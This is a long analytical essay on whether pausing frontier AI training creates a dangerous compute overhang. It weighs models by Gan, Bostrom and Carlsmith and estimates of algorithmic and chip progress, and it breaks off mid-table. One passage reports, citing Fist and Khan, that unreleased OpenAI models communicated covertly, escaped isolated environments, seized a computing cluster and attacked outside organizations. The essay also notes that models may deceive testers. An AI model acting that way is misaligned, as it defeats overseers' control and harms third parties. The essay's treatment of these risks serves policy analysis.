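In Gan's scenario, the lab moves twice as fast after the 12-month pause as it otherwise would have at the first level of capability, and 1.35 times as fast at the last. Suppose that safety research still achieves nothing and that each step at full speed is as dangerous as before. If the exponent ζ is 2, so that doubling the speed quadruples the step hazard per month, the faster climb adds about 0.29 to the total. This is more than the pause removes, so the probability of catastrophe rises by about 2.7 points instead of falling by 4.72. The pause raises the probability only if ζ is above about 1.6, the value at which doubling the speed roughly triples the step hazard per month.

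The overhang argument can therefore hold in this model, but only if danger rises much more than proportionally with speed. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and it is hard to say whether it should be 1.2 or 2. In this scenario, those two values lead to opposite conclusions.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that policy may offset some of the danger even when ζ is above 1. People who expect faster growth expect a richer future and are willing to give up more now to protect it. This reasoning assumes a planner who sets safety policy well, so it is less reassuring about labs that race each other after a pause.

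### Learning first, then repeating the normal path

A lab can also pause without catching up quickly afterwards. Under a rule Gan calls learn-then-replay, the lab first puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, reaching each level later by the length of the pause.

Growing compute makes the second stage cheap. In a year, the lab's compute quadruples, so it can repeat the path with an eighth of its compute instead of half:

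(1/2) · K = (1/8) · 4K

It can give the remaining seven eighths of the chips to safety research or to customers. Those chips then don't power a jump, and takeoff still lasts 18 months after the restart.

Whether resuming at the original pace is safer than fast catch-up depends on what safety research can achieve. If it achieves nothing, a year's pause followed by the original pace raises the probability of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points, because of the hazard of waiting, while fast catch-up lowers it by 4.72. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, the original pace is safer, because researchers have more time to learn before AI reaches each dangerous level. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability-research compute to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the lab then repeats the normal path and 20 percent if it resumes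 with half of its enlarged stock of compute, although the pause in the second case also starts six weeks later.

The full version of the rule, which puts all spare compute into safety research throughout, is safer still. It leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, or 8 percent if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that lower productivity, the lab can still keep total danger across the industry below about 5 percent a month and reach every milestone no more than a year late. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both limits.

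This safety requires giving customers nothing until takeoff ends at month 30, so over five years they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received. In an alternative plan, the lab learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity.

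The rule works best if lessons from early models still protect people from later ones. Gan also considers a case in which half of the knowledge loses its value during takeoff, while stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive. The best time for a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9.2. This fits Amodei's view that researchers had too little to study in 2023, but the later timing brings the pause closer to the point where waiting itself becomes dangerous.

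Learn-then-replay also needs a regulator to limit capability research long after the pause has ended, because the overhang remains. At every stage of the repeated path, the lab has four times the compute it would have had at full speed. If the limit disappeared, the lab could return to spending half its compute on capability research and immediately go twice as fast.

### Growing compute in a pause between countries

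Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* applies the same equations to a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and at first about 81 percent of its progress comes from adopting the leader's advances. Both countries stop capability research, so the gap stays the same, but their compute keeps growing.

At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. As this time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to deter cheating, and at some point the burden of inspection outweighs what a country gains from the agreement.

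In Gan's main example, that point comes at month 18.9. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, it would come at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones it to at least month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement also lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. Rivals have less time when they are more equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, at the start it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too soon for any agreement at the main example's monitoring cost.

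These dates depend on the values that each country places on survival and on control of AI, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. They also rest on the assumption that the follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the frozen frontier. If the advantage instead goes to the country that finishes takeoff first, the accumulated compute can help the country that kept its word. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which waits until the agreed date. The leader then restarts with three years of extra chips and finishes takeoff first, at month 39.6.

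## Whether an expected jump is as dangerous as a surprise

In Gan's model, whether a fast catch-up makes a pause more dangerous depends on how steeply danger rises with speed. Preparation can make that rise less steep by helping society cope with faster progress. People can also anticipate a jump after a pause, unlike an unexpected breakthrough at one lab. Anyone who follows chip sales can estimate how much compute has accumulated, and if the pause has an end date, they will know that too.

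### The same progress at two speeds

Suppose a pause stops AI progress for two years, and developers then make all the missed progress at once. This is the worst case for a pause, since developers end up as far along as they would have been without it.

Both paths reach the same level of capability on the same date, so people have two years to prepare either way. On the steady path they work with stronger and stronger models during that time, while on the paused path they have only today's models.

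The cost of the jump therefore depends on how much more people learn from stronger models. Say that a year with the intermediate models is worth r times as much, as preparation, as a year of the pause. The steady path provides 2r units of preparation. The paused path provides 2 units during the pause, plus rT units if developers take T years to catch up. The two paths are equal when

T = 2 − 2/r

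| Value of a year with intermediate models (r) | Catch-up time at which the paths are equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 3 | 16 months |
| 10 | About 22 months |

If r is 2 and developers catch up in six months, the paused path provides 3 units and the steady path 4, so the pause leaves people less prepared. If catching up takes 18 months, the paused path provides 5 units, which is more than the steady path but less than the 6 units people would get if progress resumed at its old rate. The overhang then halves the benefit of the pause but doesn't make it harmful. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that an overhang reduces a pause's benefit from the claim that it makes the pause harmful, because people who say that an overhang counts against a pause often don't make clear which they mean.

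These figures measure preparation for the last level of capability. If AI becomes dangerous halfway to that level, the steady path reaches the dangerous point after one year and the paused path after two. With r at 2, the paths then provide equal preparation even if the jump takes no time.

### What speed takes away

Carlsmith's case for restraint starts from the premise that researchers need time to find out how to make each generation of models safe before developers build it. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of this research eventually, but they will need time too. A jump squeezes several stages into one, so researchers would have to align the last generation with methods that nobody had tried on the ones in between.

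Outside the labs, people who defend against attacks would have less time as well. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, by Fist and Khan of the think tank Institute for Progress, describes the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as a significant jump in AI's cybersecurity skills that shook government and industry. Fist and Khan can't rule out jumps of that size every week or even every day once AI automates AI research. They note that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If progress sped up while that delay stayed the same, the models available to the public would fall further behind the ones companies use internally.

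Their scenario involves no pause, which complicates the comparison. If progress would be that fast even without a pause, there would be less time with intermediate models for a pause to eliminate.

Governments tend to make worse rules in a hurry. Fist and Khan expect that serious risks from automated AI research would create political pressure for badly designed or draconian policies, citing a recently proposed ban on AI data centers. They also worry that competition pushes companies to spend on capabilities instead of monitoring. Both problems would be worst just after a restart, when every lab has new compute and wants to use it first. Gan's results do include one advantage of speed, which is that each dangerous model spends less time as the most advanced one.

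### What warning makes possible

During a pause, governments can write rules and train inspectors, researchers can design tests for the models they expect, and companies and the public can learn to use the models they already have. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) uses "overhang" for a different gap, between what models can do and what people have learned to do with them, and argues that slower model improvement would shrink it. His own experience shows this lag, since he published an argument for the importance of AI agents before he started programming with them. Tom Reed reports one speaker's view that society could spend years learning to use existing systems better even if all training stopped.

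Some of these preparations would help more than others with models that nobody has seen. Protective equipment works against an engineered virus no matter which model helped design it, and a law that lets inspectors into a lab still applies when the lab trains a new model. Safety tests carry over less well, because their designers can only cover misbehavior they have seen or imagined. Detailed findings about one model may not apply to a successor built differently.

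Computer security depends on both kinds of preparation. Fist and Khan point out that defenders can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get access to it, as in Project Glasswing and a US government program that provides 30 days of early access. Years of warning can't fully replace those 30 days, because defenders need the new model itself. Fist and Khan think fixing weaknesses in advance is much harder in biology, and defenses may not be ready in time. Warning is worth more there, if governments use it to build defenses that work against many threats.

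People can know that a jump is coming without knowing what it will produce. If chips quadruple during a pause, a regulator can plan for labs with four times the compute, but can't tell from that number whether the resulting models will deceive their testers. Even the developers training a model can miss such behavior. In July 2026, according to Fist and Khan, copies of unreleased OpenAI models found ways to communicate during training and internal testing and exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They found flaws in shared software, escaped their isolated environments, took control of a computing cluster and attacked outside organizations. This happened even though OpenAI knew it was testing new models and had isolated them as a precaution.

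A known restart date also helps people who want to race. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists several ways the philosopher thinks a moratorium could backfire. One is that many developers could end up crowded just below the permitted threshold, ready to race when the moratorium lifts. A date that lets regulators plan would also let those developers buy chips, collect data and prepare their training runs. An unexpected end would give developers less time to prepare, but it would also catch regulators unprepared.

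### Bostrom's case for waiting late and briefly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without it. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these numbers, launching immediately increases life expectancy unless the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is above 97 percent.

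Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety work reduces that chance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the following best waiting times for a simple version of the model, without any discount on future years:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
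| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall takes a 50 percent risk to 45 percent after one year. Bostrom's assumptions imply that waiting should end when the risk P reaches

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and λ is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19 percent. If it falls by 50 percent a year, they should wait until it is about 3 percent.

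In a fuller version of the model, safety progress is moderate until developers have a system ready to become AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at least equal to a human's. Until then, researchers don't know the design of the system they will have to make safe. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their research, so Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower gains after that. The best plan is often to build such a system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he favors speeding up the earlier stage to reach the windfall sooner.

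This gives a reason to set r high in the two-path comparison. In Bostrom's view, researchers learn fastest from the system they are about to deploy, and a pause on frontier training keeps them from having that system. But a lab that restarts quickly could still learn this way if it waited between training the new system and deploying it, so the danger comes from a jump followed immediately by deployment.

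Bostrom also models safety tests. People start out considering seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. A system with risk p fails each test with probability p. Leaving aside any safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average to about 20 percent and a second to about 12 percent. The best plan is therefore to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. People can agree on such a plan during a pause, but they can only run the tests once they have the system.

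All these calculations assume that risk falls with time and safety work, so they leave out overhang. Bostrom discusses overhang separately, in a list of ways a pause could backfire. He adds a more extreme case, in which the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run superintelligence and nobody can govern it any longer. That danger grows during the pause, so a careful restart would not remove it. Bostrom also warns that an early pause could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

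Critics have mostly objected to whose interests Bostrom counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom ignores future generations and doesn't ask whether people consent to the gamble. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he fears that policymakers will treat Bostrom's calculations as advice. In a note to the forum version of his paper, Bostrom says choosing the best timeline overall would require considering factors he left out.

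Carlsmith also calls leaving out future people a glaring moral omission, and he questions the death rate. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over the 40 years, so one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. Carlsmith counts about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, or 0.75 percent. The lower figure is better for judging a short pause, because most deaths among people alive today are still decades away. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by half each year, using the lower figure lengthens the best wait from 3.9 years to about 5.7.

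### Carlsmith on time gained and later speed

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for civilization. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both this risk and the risk of individual death, delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the danger from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

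That sum describes an ideal pause, which governments can start and stop at will without side effects. Carlsmith lists overhangs among the possible side effects in practice, since the built-up progress could harm a civilization that hasn't adapted to it. Suppose a two-year pause reduces the danger from misaligned AI by 2 points a year, or 4 in total, while other existential risks add 0.2 points over the two years. By the same arithmetic, the pause makes civilization safer unless the faster progress afterwards adds more than 3.8 points of risk.

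The balance gets worse as a pause goes on. Carlsmith expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, because researchers make the easiest gains first. Suppose safety work removes 2 points of danger in the first year of a pause and half as much in each later year, while the stock of chips doubles every year. In the fourth year, safety work removes only a quarter of a point, while the stock grows from 8 to 16 times its original size. If that growth makes the jump more dangerous by over a quarter of a point, it outweighs the year's research.

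The value of a pause also depends on who does the research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the problem quickly, so he wants any restraint to allow AI systems to do alignment research, with enough compute to run them. If a pause starts before AI can do this work well, progress will depend on slow human research. The alternative is to make humans more intelligent through biology, but he expects that to take more than a decade, and by then the overhang could be very large.

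Carlsmith prefers stepwise restraint, which would let researchers study each new generation of AI, even after a long wait, before developers moved on to the next. He would adjust the safety standards if projects outside the agreement started catching up.

### When the expected jump is the lesser danger

An expected jump after a pause is less dangerous than steady progress if AI becomes dangerous early in the range of capability that developers would cross, because the pause then delays the danger itself. The same is true if steady progress would have rushed through the last levels anyway, or if the main threats call for defenses that don't depend on the details of a new model. In each case, governments and labs have to use the time. The less likely superintelligence was to arrive during the pause, the less time the pause gains them.

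The expected jump is the greater danger if the worst problems appear only in models near the top of the range and developers get there within months. Knowing the date and the number of chips would then help researchers little, because they would need time with models that don't yet exist. The danger grows if chips keep accumulating during a long pause or if many rivals are waiting for the same date. If labs could use all their new compute on the first day and deploy the results without testing, two years of warning might leave people less prepared than two years of steady progress.

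## Measurements of algorithmic progress when training runs stop growing

In the round-number example, a two-year pause led to a 4-fold jump if algorithms did not improve and a 36-fold jump if their efficiency kept tripling every year. Nobody has observed which is closer to the truth, because the largest training runs grew throughout the years researchers have measured. Researchers estimate how much algorithms would improve during a pause by breaking past progress into parts and asking which parts needed larger runs.

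### Progress at a fixed score

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, fell 44-fold by 2019. This measure leaves out anything that only newer methods can do. Older methods might have needed an impractically large amount of compute to do the same, so the 44-fold figure may greatly understate the progress.

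The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months. From data on hundreds of models, they estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their main statistical model assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. They also tested versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time, but saw little sign of such a change and left it out of the main model.

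Later estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, collected them in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The central estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Ho's best guess is now 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. His estimate includes gains in post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

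Small samples can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone, a fivefold gain every month would imply a 244 million-fold gain in a year. The 2024 study also assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argues that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

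### Gains that need large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain the 22,000-fold gain by testing innovations separately. The researchers trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced later innovations with the older methods. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. The tested innovations and the Transformer itself together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

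They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes, up to about 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance to 29-fold at a stronger one. If the trend continued up to the compute of notable models in 2023, the switch to Transformers would account for a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data, would add 3.7-fold at that scale. The total gain comes to about 3,360-fold, and these two innovations account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

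If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new algorithms came from using two innovations at ever larger scale. A series of ever larger modern Transformers becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over a plain Transformer stays at 2-fold, so that comparison shows no progress. A lab that restarts after a pause already has the Transformer, so if it has four times the chips, it gains whatever four times the compute adds to a Transformer. Adding the growing advantage over LSTMs would count the same improvement twice.

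The main weakness of this result is that its conclusion goes far beyond its experiments. Epoch AI objects that the researchers extrapolated from tiny runs to runs about 100,000 times larger, and did not test better data or post-training. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, so scale alone cannot explain the improvement.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested the same distinction on two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly different versions reached the same performance. Three innovations that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold efficiency gain in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger. Two others, which they expected to help only at large scale, made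 the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one about as efficient as the standard version.

These results are rough. One of the two innovations, sparse attention, reached a lower error than the standard version in the larger model, so it should have counted as an improvement under the study's definition. If the gains that supposedly work at any scale halve when a model doubles in size, small experiments may also overstate their size in frontier models.

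The type of gain also affects when progress becomes visible. In the normal formula for effective compute, A · T, better algorithms (A) help at any level of training compute (T). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a lab has enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, T) · T

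Suppose that A and T both start at 1, and that a two-year pause holds training runs at their old size while A rises to 9 and the stock of chips quadruples. Under the normal formula, developers can use the better algorithms under the cap, so their models go from 1 to 9 during the pause and then jump to 36 after it, a sudden increase of only 4-fold. In the extreme case, models stay at 1 during the pause and then jump to 16. If algorithmic gains need scale, the total increase could therefore be smaller but the jump after the pause larger.

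Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. During a pause, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at the permitted size.

### Better data and cheaper small models

Better training data may have contributed more to efficiency gains than better algorithms have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a typical training method from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical public dataset from each year. At the largest compute budget they tried, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, data and methods improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

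Developers can keep filtering data during a ban on large runs and test the results on small models. But most of the improvement in this study came from choosing better parts of the same collection of web pages, which developers can repeat only a limited number of times. Larger models may also benefit less, because they have room to learn from worse data. Patel and Han did not test synthetic (AI-generated) data, which might get around the limit.

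Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that core training methods, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better algorithms, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. The last three multiply to 100-fold over seven years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

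The size of the overhang depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The following table shows the overhang under four estimates for a two-year pause in which the stock of chips quadruples.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in one year | Gain in two years | Combined with four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core training methods only | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 7-fold |
| Methods and data in small models | 1.57-fold | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
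| Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Ho's 2026 guess, with post-training | 10-fold | 100-fold | 400-fold |

The two lower figures leave out important sources of progress, and the two higher ones probably include gains that depended on growing runs.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to try their ideas on real models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. A pause on the largest runs alone might leave most research compute available.

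Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with only the compute that trained GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still take many chips. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips, so an innovation that helps most at large scale can sometimes be discovered without a large training run.

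However, Barnett counts all innovations equally and includes only the experiments in the papers that introduced them, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale. The compute used to develop each innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap far below the size of frontier training runs could slow research.

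Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make experiment compute the only input to algorithmic progress. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, algorithmic efficiency, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much more researchers find when they have more compute, and β measures how much harder each further proportional gain becomes. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the researchers conclude that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of time horizons.

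They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon should therefore rise with compute in a straight line, with the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points, one shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of family and test, or 95 percent after a correction for how well each model had used its compute. This supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

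The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent. But the model assumes that AI researchers cannot drive progress without more compute.

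### Whether researchers can replace compute

A limit on experiments would have less effect if labs could make up for missing compute by hiring more people or running more AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this using data on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company uses more of one input when the other becomes relatively expensive. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely replace compute, but if it is near 0, the two have to grow together.

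The elasticity Whitfill and Wu estimated depended on which input they used. It was 2.58 with total research compute, and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, with the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its frontier models. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, whereas the later estimate for OpenAI suggests that experiments used several times as much compute as final runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

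A pause would change this second measure. As frontier runs grow, each full-size experiment takes more compute, so a lab needs more chips to run the same number. If a pause caps the size of runs and the lab's stock of chips quadruples, the lab can run four times as many experiments at that size. Research on models under the cap could then speed up, although researchers still couldn't check which ideas work on larger models.

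In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. For now, much of the evidence is informal. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the program would move about five times faster with ten times the compute. If the same relationship held in reverse, cutting experiment compute by 90 percent would slow progress to about a fifth of its current rate.

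### Improvements made without training

Developers can also make an existing model more useful without training it further. They can write better instructions, connect it to tools, or give it more time to work on each problem. If a model solves a task half the time and a reliable test can recognize a correct answer, two independent attempts raise the success rate to 75 percent and three raise it to 87.5 percent. Much of this work consists of writing text and short programs, so it needs few chips and would be very hard to ban.

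Some gains that people attribute to better use of a model require training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all of OpenAI's gains came from post-training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. A ban on only new base models would still allow post-training.

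Better tools and instructions have limits, since the easiest improvements may come first and running many attempts or AI agents at once uses a lot of compute. These improvements have a mixed effect on the overhang. People would benefit from them during the pause, which spreads part of the progress over time. But developers could apply many of the same tools to a stronger model as soon as training resumed, so the first models after a pause might become useful faster than their predecessors did.

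### A method that needs far less compute

All these estimates describe improvements to roughly the kind of AI that exists now. Byrnes expects that a different kind will eventually replace it, one that needs very little compute to reach human-level general intelligence and doesn't depend on large amounts of training data. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, expects an "age of research" from 2026, after five years of scaling.

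If a method like Byrnes's is possible, someone could discover it during a ban on large training runs and use it without breaking the ban. Accumulated chips would make the discovery more dangerous, because whoever made it could run many copies of the resulting system at once, but the discovery would cause the jump, not a restart of large runs. The Transformer shows that one new design can matter more than years of small improvements. But it became more useful as training runs grew, so it offers little evidence that the next design will need very little compute.

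### What continues under each kind of pause

Whitfill and colleagues' equation gives a rough idea of how limits on experiments affect the jump. Suppose β is 1, so the same experiments always add the same absolute amount of efficiency, and suppose that when the pause begins, efficiency is growing fast enough to triple in a year. If experiment compute then stops growing, efficiency still rises each year by about 1.1 times its starting level, reaching 3.2 times that level after two years. The last row of the table uses the Gemini researcher's guess in reverse.

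| What happens to experiment compute | Algorithmic gain in two years | Combined with four times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing as before | 9-fold | 36-fold |
| It stays at its starting level | 3.2-fold | 13-fold |
| It falls by 90 percent | 1.4-fold | 6-fold |

If a pause stops only large training runs, labs can keep working on data, algorithms and post-training, and can move chips from final runs to experiments. The 36-fold figure is still probably too high, because part of the past tripling came from larger runs. A cut in experiment compute has less effect on innovations that need little computation and on the tools around existing models.

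AI systems that do research could change these results. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed constant. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, progress would keep accelerating if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 percent more productive.

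In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Even if it were accurate, the gain would average 9 percent for each point of the index's 16-point rise since February 2025. That is below the threshold, though they think the effect of each point is growing. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the same formula gives a lower threshold of about 7 percent. But Ho and Whitfill find that allowing for compute bottlenecks cuts the returns to research by about a factor of three, which would raise the threshold.

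Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so AI researchers could keep working faster without more chips. A pause that stops large training runs but lets AI systems do research could then end with much better algorithms than the table suggests. Whether limiting experiment compute would prevent this depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is closer to the truth. Millions of AI researchers could make up for much of the cut if research labor can substitute for compute, but otherwise most of them would lack the chips to run experiments.

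## Data on chips, investment and staff during a halt

In the round-number example of a two-year pause, the stock of chips quadruples while training stops. Companies would have to keep buying chips they could not yet use for frontier training, and probably buy more each year, for this to happen. Whether they would depends partly on how much recent growth came from better chips and how much from investors who expected revenue from new models to cover the cost of the chips.

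### Better chips, more chips and more money

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This 2.5-fold annual growth is slower than the roughly sixfold growth in 2023, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

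The total stock of compute has grown at a similar rate. Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, estimates that it grew 2.6-fold in a year, so companies bought more than 60 percent of the year-end stock during that year.

Data on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, make it possible to separate the causes of growth. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. The comparison below adds up its estimates for each type of TPU.

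| Google's TPUs | Last quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 403,000 | 609,000 | 1.5-fold |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.21 | 0.46 | 2.2-fold |
| Total H100-equivalents | 84,000 | 283,000 | 3.4-fold |
| Estimated cost | $1.14 billion | $2.33 billion | 2.0-fold |

Google got 3.4 times the compute for about twice the money. Better chips contributed more to the increase than additional chips did, but the balance changes from one period to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026 and their total compute doubled, so most of that increase came from more chips.

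Of the parts of this growth, spending depends most directly on what investors expect from new models, and companies can cut it within months. The number of chips changes some time after spending does. Chip designs would probably keep improving for a while, because manufacturers plan new generations years ahead, but a long slump would eventually reduce the money for designing them.

### The claim of 64 times the compute per dollar

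Logan, the LessWrong commenter who calculated a 32,000-fold jump, expected chips to become 64 times better for the same money during a three-year pause. That requires a fourfold improvement every year. At the commonly used estimate of 1.4-fold a year, the gain over three years is about 2.7-fold.

Correcting Logan's timing, so that a fourfold gain takes two years instead of one, lowers the figure to 8-fold. The rest of the difference arises because Logan measured how fast two gaming cards run existing models. A lab planning a training run cares about the cost of a whole system of chips, which has fallen more slowly.

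Newer data give somewhat different rates, but none is close to Logan's. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in spending gives a rough estimate of how much more compute each dollar buys.

| Data | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in spending | Compute per dollar after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
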